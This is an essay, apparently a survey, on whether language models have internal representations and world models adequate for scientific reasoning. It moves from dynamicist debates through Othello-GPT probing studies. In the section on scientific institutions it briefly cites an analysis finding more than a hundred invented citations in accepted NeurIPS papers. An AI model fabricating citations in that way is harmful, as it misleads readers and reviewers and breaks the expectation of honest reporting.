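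An engineer could also build a governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and repeats. That governor would clearly use representations. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms lag behind when the speed changes, so they match the formula for cos θ only once they have settled. Van Gelder concluded that the arms and the engine influence each other in a way too complex to describe as one representing the other.

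Bechtel replies in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does stand in for the engine's speed. He divides the device into an engine, a pair of arms and a valve, which work by different physical principles. The valve can regulate the engine only because the angle of the arms carries information about the speed. Van Gelder had pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that these explanations describe one thing standing in for another without using the word "representation".

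The arms even seem able to misrepresent the engine's speed. If rust held them at 60 degrees while the engine slowed, the valve would stay partly closed, and the arms would be failing at what Watt used them for. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post sympathetic to van Gelder, concedes much of Bechtel's case. Anthony Chemero, another dynamicist, allows that one can describe the arms as representing the speed but argues that this description adds nothing, because the equations already explain what the governor does. His argument is close to Ramsey's objection and is stronger than the claim that the governor contains no representations.

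Nobody thinks that a governor has a mind. But van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, defends the general claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and one of his examples is finger-wagging. People can wag their two index fingers in mirror image or in parallel, but as they speed up, parallel wagging suddenly gives way to mirror-image wagging. A standard model describes how far the fingers are out of step, φ, by

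dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

In the model, mirror-image wagging (φ = 0) is always stable, but parallel wagging (φ = π) is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. Because b/a falls as the fingers speed up, parallel wagging eventually becomes unstable and the fingers switch to mirror-image wagging. The model accounts for this switch without including an internal representation of the fingers.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their view radical enactivism, deny that varying with something is enough to give a state content. The angle of a governor's arms varies with the steam engine's speed, but on their view that doesn't make the angle true or false. They think that much perception and action has no content, and that thoughts which can be true or false depend on public language and shared practices. Their view allows scientists to think about the world and form theories that can be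 true or false, but it has to explain how people who start with contentless skills come to do so.

### Problems about the absent and the abstract

The spindle connects the governor to the engine at every moment, but Kepler had no such connection to the positions of Mars that Brahe had recorded years earlier. *Doing without representing?* (Clark and Toribio, 1994) calls problems like Kepler's "representation-hungry". As Facchin explains the term, these problems involve targets that are absent or abstract. A target is absent if it sends no signal that the thinker can use, and abstract if its signals are too varied or unruly to guide behaviour directly. The pope's belongings are abstract in this sense because his ring and his robes look nothing alike.

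Clark and Toribio give the example of macaques. The support of a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey that they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. It is hard to see how they could do this without some inner record of who groomed whom. Clark and Toribio argue that governors and simple robots are poor evidence that such behavior can be explained without representations, because these systems always have a suitable signal to respond to. They don't claim that such an explanation is impossible.

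Many scientific problems are representation-hungry. Newton reasoned about a projectile that nobody had fired. He also treated a falling stone and the moon as instances of one kind of motion, although no obvious signal marks them as alike. An anomaly is a mismatch between an observation and a theory's prediction, and a telescope can show only a planet's actual position, not the predicted one.

Facchin replies that even when a target is absent, information about it can be available in the environment. A visitor who has never been to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away, by following signs and metro maps. Sudoku solvers write possible numbers in the cells, and some wasps mark places with chemicals instead of remembering that they have been there. Kepler likewise had Brahe's records and could calculate on paper. A language model that writes down the order of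 the cups after each shuffle does something similar.

External notation may well explain how people store data and carry out long calculations. But Brahe's records are themselves representations, so this reply moves some of the representing from the head to the page. People also have to interpret what is on the page. Facchin treats how they do this as a separate question, because he argues only that the challenge fails, not that minds have no representations. The reply is weakest at explaining new hypotheses. For example, the proposal that Mars has an elliptical orbit was not in Brahe's records of the planet's positions.

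The reply is also weaker for language models than for people. If someone asks a model for the capital of Poland without giving it any documents, the answer is not in its surroundings, so the information must come from inside the model. Facchin denies that connection weights are representations, because they stay fixed while a network runs and each holds information about many things at once. The remaining candidates are the activations. His example of a network without representations can tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, but it has no layers between input and output, whereas a language model has many.

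Facchin also argues that those who posit representations usually treat ordinary vision as representation-hungry. A ball casts the same image on the eye as one twice as large and twice as far away, so the image alone doesn't reveal the ball's size. If dynamicists have explained some perception and movement without representations, as Clark and Toribio grant, they have already solved some representation-hungry problems. But the cases Clark and Toribio grant are simple, and success with them is weak evidence that the same methods would explain Newton's comparison of the stone and the moon.

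### Meaning and the giving of reasons

Notation works only among people who agree on how to use it. Inferentialists, who follow Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, think that meaning comes from such shared practices. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but a person who says "that's red" is also committed to its being coloured, can't consistently add that it is green all over, and may have to give reasons if someone disagrees. Brandom thinks that understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it and what would entitle someone to make it. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, a practice he calls scorekeeping. On this view, Kepler's claim about Mars has its content partly because it committed him to positions of the planet that other astronomers could check.

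Brandom accepts that people represent things, but he explains representation by inference, whereas the parity argument explains reasoning by representation. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies Brandom's view to language models. He argues that in a conversation between a person and a model, only the person judges whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and the answer has no standing until someone takes it up. He argues that a better internal model of the world would not change this, because it would be "a representation without a practice". He also holds that conventions language models settle on among themselves count as norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms.

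Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a model has met his condition, because the condition concerns the model's position in a practice, not its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. Because of this focus on position, his view explains responsibility better than it explains discovery. If a model derives the inverse-square law from Kepler's rule, Fenoglio can explain why a physicist who publishes the derivation has to answer for it, but not why the model got the derivation right. That explanation has to come from what happens inside the model.

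An inferentialist could instead argue, much as Piantadosi and Hill do, that a model grasps meanings if its states play the right inferential roles. Millière and Buckner doubt that this is enough, because a model may have learned which sentences tend to follow which without being bound by any norm about which *should* follow. Fenoglio's account avoids this problem by applying the norms to people rather than to the model.

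### Beliefs without evidence about mechanisms

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also proceed without first settling on a theory of inner representation, but reach the opposite conclusion about language models. They start from what they take to be a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Answering questions correctly is normally good evidence of knowing the answers, and actions are normally good evidence of intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever conclude that language models reason and have beliefs, desires and plans. Some functionalists might say that answering well *constitutes* having a mind, but Cappelen and Dever treat it as strong evidence of one, just as finding Jones with a knife beside a corpse is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

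One of Cappelen and Dever's examples is a puzzle about a race in which four people run and exactly two of them tie. Claude has to say how many results are possible. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 3! = 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, which gives 36. Cappelen and Dever think a correct answer is good evidence that Claude reasoned its way to it, even if Claude shows no working.

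They argue that finding the right mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish this. It isn't necessary because a speaker might produce sentences by shortcuts and still count as following the rules of grammar, if other people's corrections keep the shortcuts in line with those rules. It isn't sufficient because researchers supply the labels. When they find the image that most excites part of a network and call it a dog's snout, the label doesn't make that part of the network about snouts. Functional accounts try to explain what does, and Cappelen and Dever allow that probing combined with philosophical argument could support claims about content.

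Cappelen and Dever's account of rule-following fits grammar better than science. Shortcuts shaped by years of correction will usually give the right result in familiar cases, but a scientist with a new hypothesis often has to derive consequences that nobody has checked before. A correct answer is also weaker evidence of reasoning when the system could easily have got it another way. Cappelen and Dever accept that someone can answer correctly from memory, and the race puzzle may have been in a model's training data. A correct answer to a version with five runners, exactly two of whom tie, would be better evidence, because the answer is 10 × 4! = 240 and a model that had memorised the original answer, 36, would get it wrong. Cappelen and Dever can welcome such tests, because they accept that further evidence could overturn the inference from correct answers to reasoning. But evidence about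 a model's internal workings could overturn it too, for example by showing that the model had retrieved a stored answer.

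## The view that science needs more than representation

Someone can accept that representations explain behaviour and still reject premise 1 of the parity argument, which says that scientific reasoning consists of building and transforming representations. On this view, Kepler needed an internal model of Mars's orbit and something else as well. Defenders of the view disagree about what else he needed, and their suggestions include a grasp of why a theory is needed, beliefs held before the evidence supports them, the right kind of step from one representation to the next, and a community that catches mistakes.

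### Dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi challenge the inference that a system with an internal model therefore understands. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand the world. They test the inference on cases from philosophy and mathematics, including a computer made of dominoes that Douglas Hofstadter imagined in a 2007 book.

Each domino stands on a spring and pops back up shortly after it falls, so chains of dominoes can carry signals repeatedly, through forks, junctions and loops. The builder has arranged the chains to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The loops then test possible divisors. A signal runs down a "divisor stretch" if one of them divides 641 exactly, or down a "prime stretch" if none does.

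An onlooker notices that one domino in the divisor stretch never falls, and asks why. Suppose the onlooker has an internal model of the usual kind, which tracks objects and how they change. For every domino i and time t, the model contains a value sᵢ(t), which is 1 if the domino is down and 0 if it is standing, and a rule for calculating the values at one moment from those at the moment before. This model predicts every fall correctly. But the only explanation it provides is that the domino's neighbour never fell, because *its* neighbour never fell, and so on back to the start, so the onlooker learns only that nothing the first domino set in motion reached this one.

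A much better answer is that 641 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 641 is about 25.3, so only nine primes need checking:

| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

None of the divisions of 641 leaves a remainder of zero, so no signal enters the divisor stretch. Someone who knows this also knows that the domino will fall for 642 and stay up for 643, another prime, and that an electronic machine running the same test would find no divisor of 641. The domino-tracking model could predict the results for 642 and 643 by simulating each run, but nothing in it connects those results with each other or with the electronic machine.

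Primality alone doesn't explain what the domino does. If the builder had misplaced one domino, a signal might have strayed into the divisor stretch whatever the number was, so a full explanation also includes how the dominoes are laid out. In Marr's terms, the onlooker who tracks the dominoes has a perfect model of the implementation but doesn't know what the task is.

### A proof and an atom

Henri Poincaré drew a similar distinction about mathematics. Some people think they understand a proof once they have checked that each step follows from earlier ones. Most also want to know why the steps come in that order, and until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

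Gupta and Pruthi's example is a proof that Don Zagier published in 1990 in a single sentence. It shows that every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Take all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. Zagier gives a rule that turns each triple into another:

- if x < y − z, it becomes (x + 2z, z, y − x − z)
- if y − z < x < 2y, it becomes (2y − x, y, x − y + z)
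- if x > 2y, it becomes (x − 2y, x − y + z, y)

Applying the rule twice brings back the original triple, so the rule pairs up all the triples except those it leaves unchanged. It leaves exactly one unchanged, (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs the triples in a different way. Since their number is odd, this swap must also leave at least one triple unchanged, so that triple has y = z. For that triple, p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares.

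For p = 13, the three triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's rule leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and pairs the other two. Swapping y and z pairs (1, 1, 3) with (1, 3, 1) and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, so 13 = 3² + 2².

A patient reader can verify all this with school algebra and still have no idea where the rule with three cases came from. Many mathematicians say the same of themselves. Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of what understanding a proof involves, which includes telling the key steps from the routine ones, explaining why a step was natural to try, and giving an overview of the whole. Here the overview is that one counts the same set in two ways. A system that only checks that each line follows from the ones before can do none of this.

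Their remaining case is Bohr's atom. Classical physics implied that an orbiting electron would give off light across a continuous range of frequencies, so the sharp lines in the light from heated hydrogen were a puzzle. In Bohr's theory each permitted orbit has its own energy, and a jump inwards releases the difference as light of frequency ν:

hν = E(outer) − E(inner)

Here h is Planck's constant. For hydrogen, the energy of the nth orbit is −13.6/n² electronvolts, so an electron that drops from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.9 electronvolts, the energy of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Popper held that someone who doesn't know about the spectral lines can't understand the theory as the solution to a problem, because without them the rule permitting only certain orbits seems arbitrary.

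### Representing the abstract facts too

A defender of representation can reply that a system might also represent primality, the strategy of a proof, or the problem Bohr faced. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and argue that if internal states can stand for anything at all, the defender can account for every failure of understanding by adding another state, so nothing could count against the theory. The explanation also becomes circular, because it amounts to the claim that internal models capture understanding if one puts understanding into them.

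Evidence could count against the theory if representation is meant in the demanding sense, because claims about what a network represents then have consequences that could turn out to be false. If a network trained to watch domino machines represents primality, its activations should carry information about whether a number is prime, even for numbers that weren't in its training data. Switching the relevant state from "prime" to "not prime" should make the network predict a fall in the divisor stretch, even in a machine with a different layout. And if the network misclassifies 91 (7 × 13) as prime, its predictions about the dominoes should be wrong in the corresponding way.

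The charge of circularity is harder to answer. The onlooker who tracks dominoes and the one who thinks of primality both have accurate internal models, so having such a model can't be what distinguishes them. The claim that the right representations are enough therefore has very little content until a defender explains what makes some representations the right ones for a given question. Churchland tried to do this by requiring rich and unified prototypes.

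None of the three cases distinguishes people from language models either. Textbooks describe the problem Bohr was solving, and a model trained on them can describe it too. It is much harder to notice a problem that no book has described, or to believe in a solution that the books rule out.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, think people can do this and language models can't. They imagine asking a language model trained on everything published up to 1633 about Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun. Nearly all the texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular astronomy textbooks, put the earth at the centre and predict the planets' motions well. Felin and Holweg argue that a model which learns how often words occur together would call Galileo deluded, and would be more likely to endorse Brahe's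 astrology, which was popular with educated people.

Felin and Holweg call a mismatch between what someone believes and what the available evidence supports a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat such mismatches as bias, but Felin and Holweg think new knowledge also begins with them. Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash in 1896, and in 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine had failed in public, the *New York Times* guessed that success would take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had written in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother flew a few weeks after the forecast.

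The brothers' belief led them to study how birds hold their wings when they turn, rather than what birds weigh, as LeConte had. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to work on lift. Their measurements showed that Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Both sides drew evidence from birds, and the Wrights used a causal theory of flight to decide which facts about birds mattered.

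This is the most convincing part of the argument. A table of birds and their weights doesn't indicate whether weight is the thing to look at. But the example doesn't show that the Wrights had to believe more than their evidence supported. An experiment is worth doing if

probability of success × value of success > cost

so a person who gives flight one chance in a hundred should still build a wind tunnel if success would be worth a thousand times what the work costs. By Felin and Holweg's own account, the brothers also grew more confident as they learned about the mechanics of flight, which is an ordinary response to evidence. And LeConte's conclusion was never a good inference from his data, since birds have no engines. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unpopular belief was true, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which unpopular beliefs are deluded.

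Critics have disputed the contrast with machines on several grounds. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) points out that a language model's opinions depend on the role it has been given. Claude 3 Sonnet denied that a table is conscious, but when told to act as a creative scientist, it suggested that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This is weak evidence of a contrarian belief in the relevant sense, because the suggestion led to nothing further, whereas Wilbur Wright's belief guided years of work. The review's argument about experiments is stronger. An experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that can learn to choose the next word might also learn to choose the next step of an experiment. The review accepts that a model that can't act on its surroundings can't find out anything new about them.

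Others doubt that people do anything different. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, Felipe Csaszar objects that people also learn only from past experience, and Karim Lakhani notes that the Wrights drew on thirty years of other people's research and failures. Lakhani argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that machines can search the combinations faster. Felin answers that there are astronomically many combinations and nearly all are useless, so someone still has to explain how an inventor picks the promising ones. He also cites a study by Maxime Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools chose more companies that resembled past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that occasionally do extremely well. This is evidence that prediction from past cases can steer people away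 from novelty, though the tools were built to rank investments, not to form theories.

The claim that a system trained on old text can't produce new knowledge is too strong. A proof reaches new conclusions from old premises without new data, and Millière and Buckner report that language models increasingly solve advanced competition problems that require proofs. Felin and Holweg acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might do what they say the 2024 models can't. Felin and Sako (2025), in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, recast the argument in terms of "counter-to-data" reasoning, in which people dispute what the evidence means and then run experiments to get more evidence. They also describe models failing simple puzzles, but these examples date from 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models.

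Another problem with the 1633 example is that most astronomers alive then would have given the same answer as the imaginary model, even though they could reason. The example should compare Galileo with a model that has the same books and the same telescope he had.

Researchers can now attempt something like this thought experiment, because they have trained "time-locked" models on text from before a chosen date. Felin says one family of these models, Ranke-4B from the University of Zurich, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, bears out the thought experiment because the models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. But he describes no trial in which anyone gave such a model the evidence for a later theory and asked it to explain that evidence. *Introducing talkie*, an announcement of a model trained on text from before 1930, proposes trials of roughly this kind, which would test whether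 a model can arrive at inventions from after its cutoff, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer Alan Turing described in 1936.

Either result would be hard to interpret. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens. Felin and Holweg estimate that leading models in early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion, fifty times as many, so a failure might only show that Talkie had too little training data. If Talkie succeeded, the reason might just be that later knowledge had leaked into its training data. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the project's standard base model includes some text from after 1900, and that this version starts from a stricter one. Telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date is no substitute for training on older text, because the model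 doesn't do so reliably.

### What makes a step an inference

A scientist can use a theory to direct experiments only if they can infer what it implies, and not every move from one thought to another is an inference. For example, someone who smells smoke may think of fire and then be reminded of a childhood holiday, without inferring the second thought from the first.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014 that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. Millière and Buckner point out that, on this view, if language models have no beliefs, they have nothing to hold as a reason and so can't reason, however good their answers are. Many philosophers find Boghossian's condition too demanding, because it also rules out animals and much of what people do unconsciously. The condition also faces a difficulty that goes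 back to Lewis Carroll. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing "these premises support this conclusion", then that belief is just another premise, and the person needs a further belief to get from the longer list to the conclusion. So taking the premises to support the conclusion must be something other than a belief of that kind, and it isn't clear what.

Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation without mentioning beliefs. A content-specific computation works only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. For example, a model that writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" relies on a fact about that phrase. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure to any subject. For example, "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P", whatever P and Q are about. The derivation of the inverse-square relation from Kepler's rule was non-content-specific,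 because the algebra would have been the same if r had been the length of a rope.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add that a true inference requires representations with parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and a logical rule that preserves truth. That would exclude a good deal of science. Maxwell used a mental model to work out what his vortices and idle wheels would do, and on Nersessian's account this was reasoning even where it wasn't a logical argument. Buckner's "lower bound" for inference, the least demanding standard that still separates inference from mere association, allows for such reasoning. He developed it with clever animals in mind, and it includes reasoning with maps and similarities by rules of thumb that suit the surroundings. To meet this standard, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its representations, not just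 a store of memorised responses.

Experiments on the insides of networks bear on which kind of computation they use. One that Millière and Buckner describe, by Yiwei Wu and colleagues, trained a transformer on short programs in which variables get their values from other variables. A simple example would be:

a = 7, b = 2, c = a, d = c

To give the value of d, the network must follow the chain from d to c to a. Early in training it relied on shallow tricks tied to particular contents. Later it developed a general method, in which certain attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) pass information from one position in the program to another, as if looking up addresses in a memory. The researchers intervened on the network's states and showed that this method depended on the program's structure and not on which letters or numbers appeared. So a transformer can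 acquire non-content-specific computation by learning from examples. But this network was trained only on such programs, and it is an open question whether its method counts as inference by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard.

The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a kind of abstract tag to the vectors for both, which is also a general procedure. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found a circuit for syllogisms (a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour) that works the same way for any subject matter. But other parts of the network hold knowledge about the world and can override this circuit. For example, the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid even though its first premise is false, but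 a model may reject it because it has learned that penguins don't fly.

People make the same mistake. Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed in 1983 that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect. Another content effect appears in a puzzle that Peter Wason devised. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only those could break the rule, but many people pick A and 4. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer, a cola, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, people see much more easily that they should check the beer and the 16-year-old.

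Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models tasks of both kinds and found the same pattern. The models were more accurate when logic and common knowledge agreed, and they were less confident on problems that people take longer to solve. So critics who conclude that a model isn't reasoning merely because subject matter affects its answers would have to say the same of people. The similarity doesn't show that people and models reach their answers by the same process, but it fits Shea's suggestion that human concepts support both general rules and specific associations, which sometimes compete. Kim's circuit is some evidence that something similar happens inside models.

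These accounts specify the "suitable ways" of transforming representations that premise 1 left vague. They don't explain why science gets things right. Ptolemy's followers reasoned validly from the false assumption that the heavens turn in circles, and a system that follows every rule of logic will keep a false premise until something outside the reasoning counts against it.

### Reasoners who correct one another

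The philosopher Michael Strevens attributes science's ability to correct errors to its institutions. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) summarises his 2020 book as arguing that science owes its power less to brilliant individuals than to social arrangements, above all the requirement that scientists settle their disputes by empirical evidence. On this view, the requirement allows even biased and mistaken people to produce reliable knowledge together.

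An agreed way to settle disputes deals with the difficulty that Felin and Holweg left open. Nobody could tell in advance that Galileo's unpopular belief was right and Brahe's astrology wrong, but nobody needed to, provided that observations would count in the end. Each could argue for his view as stubbornly as he liked. The Wrights could be as partisan for flight as Kelvin was against it, because testing an aeroplane would show whether it could fly.

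If Strevens is right that science is reliable because of the way scientists check one another, a single physicist doesn't have everything science needs, and a single model's biases are no reason to exclude it from a group that does. A defender of premise 1 might answer that scientists must represent the group's rules to follow them. That is true, but a scientist who represents the rules still needs a rival who will try to prove her wrong.

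Thais and colleagues doubt that AI systems fit into these arrangements as they are. An AI system has nothing to lose that compares to the career a scientist risks by fabricating data. The checks are also under strain. An analysis they cite found more than a hundred invented citations that reviewers had missed in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

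## How to tell an internal model from pattern completion

Four of the disagreements described so far turn on questions that experiments can help to answer:

1. Do language models have internal models of what texts describe, or do they only complete patterns? The evidence comes from small networks trained on board games and taxi routes, and from the activations of full language models.
2. Does a system that learns to predict something well also learn the law behind it? Researchers have tested this with networks trained on planetary orbits.
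3. Do brains and language models represent things alike? Here researchers compare brain recordings with models' activations for the same text.
4. Do AI systems that produce scientific results reason as science requires? The evidence is what such systems have done, and how they did it.

The question about internal models is the most basic for the parity argument, because premise 3 is that trained models already have states with the right causes, relations and uses.

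### Why "statistical" is the wrong contrast

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject the contrast between learning statistics and representing structure. People who think language models only complete patterns often rely on this contrast when they call the models merely statistical. The reasoning behind it, which Futrell and Mahowald call the String Statistics Strawman, is that language models can't capture the hierarchical structure of human language because they learn the statistics of strings of words, and Noam Chomsky established in 1957 that such statistics can't capture that structure. Chomsky's argument worked against simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Extending it to modern networks requires assuming that a system that learns from strings can represent only strings, which by the same reasoning would mean that children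 who learn to speak by listening can represent only sounds.

In English, for example, a speaker turns "The student who has finished is leaving" into a question by moving "is", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Has the student who finished is leaving?" Futrell and Mahowald report that some earlier networks learned a rule based on word order. They add that Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same data with a more realistic objective, and that these learned the rule based on structure. Both kinds of network learned statistically, so statistical learning does not rule out learning the structure.

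A network's correct outputs may not show whether it has an internal model or is completing patterns. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

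### Definitions of "world model" and four tests

Researchers also disagree about what they are testing for. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a deliberately modest definition. Let w be the state of the world that produced a network's input, and z the network's activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, such as a linear probe, satisfies

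g(z) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, w is the living room and φ(w) might be the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they add that no equally simple function should be able to read the description straight from the input or from the output. A further condition, that the description help to determine what the network does, makes the world model causal.

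This definition doesn't require the network to work out what would happen if something changed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a network that has learned to choose actions from past examples has a world model only if its internal state is good enough to evaluate actions that nobody took. Vafa and colleagues look only at outputs, and count a network as having recovered the world if it generates all and only the sequences that the world allows. A perfect lookup table for noughts and crosses would meet their criterion, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful.

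These definitions suggest four tests, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Test | What researchers do | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Read the state of the domain from the activations with a probe | The activations carry the information | Whether the network uses it, and whether the input already gave it away |
| Intervention | Change the decoded state and see whether behaviour changes to match | The network uses the state, at least in the cases tested | Whether its states fit together |
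| Coherence | Check that different routes to one situation lead to the same behaviour, and that different situations can be told apart | The network treats the domain as a connected whole | Whether it can work out what would happen in a situation it isn't in |
| Simulation | Ask for, or look inside for, the consequences of something absent from the input | The network can derive consequences from its representations | Whether it could have built the model, or can explain why the consequences follow |

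Harding's procedure consists mainly of decoding and intervention. Craik was referring to simulation when he described an animal trying out actions in its head.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5 or F4. They did not give the network the rules or a picture of the board, or specify which squares were neighbours.

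After training, Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again, its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

A linear probe trained to label each square of the board black, white or empty was wrong more than 20% of the time. A more powerful nonlinear probe was wrong less than 2% of the time, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved this by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine"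 refers to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right more than 99% of the time. The network only has to predict which moves the next player can make, and those depend on whose discs are where, not on their colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

A successful probe can mislead too, if the input makes the answer easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe with a "floor", the score achievable from simple facts about the input. In Othello, someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored every later change of colour, would get 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model represents the board. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, so the activations do carry information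 about which discs have changed colour.

Suppose C4 holds my disc, D4 and E4 hold yours, and F4 is empty. I may play F4 because that traps your two discs. If C4 were yours, this line would no longer make F4 legal. In their intervention, Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the network's activations until their probe's output showed one disc as changed. They then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, whereas its original predictions would have made 2.68 when compared with the same moves. On boards that no legal game can produce, it made only 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

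The result on impossible boards is the hardest to reconcile with pattern completion. None of the training games contained such a board, so the network could not have learned from them which moves usually follow one. The network also makes the matching mistake when the experiment gives it a false state, as one would expect if the state represents the board.

### Many local rules

The network works out the board in a less impressive way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, found many rules of thumb, each tied to a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When B4 or C4 does not belong to the opponent, later layers usually correct the mistake. Some neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular square a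 legal move. Of the 1,036 arrangements that matter, neurons in three of the layers identified about three quarters almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but they doubted it.

Nanda and colleagues had already noticed a related shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board state. Towards the end, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board to identify those moves.

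Othello-GPT's use of rules of thumb is compatible with its having an internal model. In Marr's terms, the rules belong to the algorithm that computes the board, and the interventions show that the network then uses the result. A transformer may also need such rules, because replaying a game takes up to sixty steps, one after another, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One reader of the interim report added that an ordinary program for checking moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks at once.

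The finding matters more for scientific reasoning than for representation. A person can state Othello's rule for trapping discs in one sentence and apply it to a board of any size, but a rule about squares A4, B4 and C4 applies only to those squares. Othello-GPT seems to represent the position well without having the game's rule in the general form a scientist would want.

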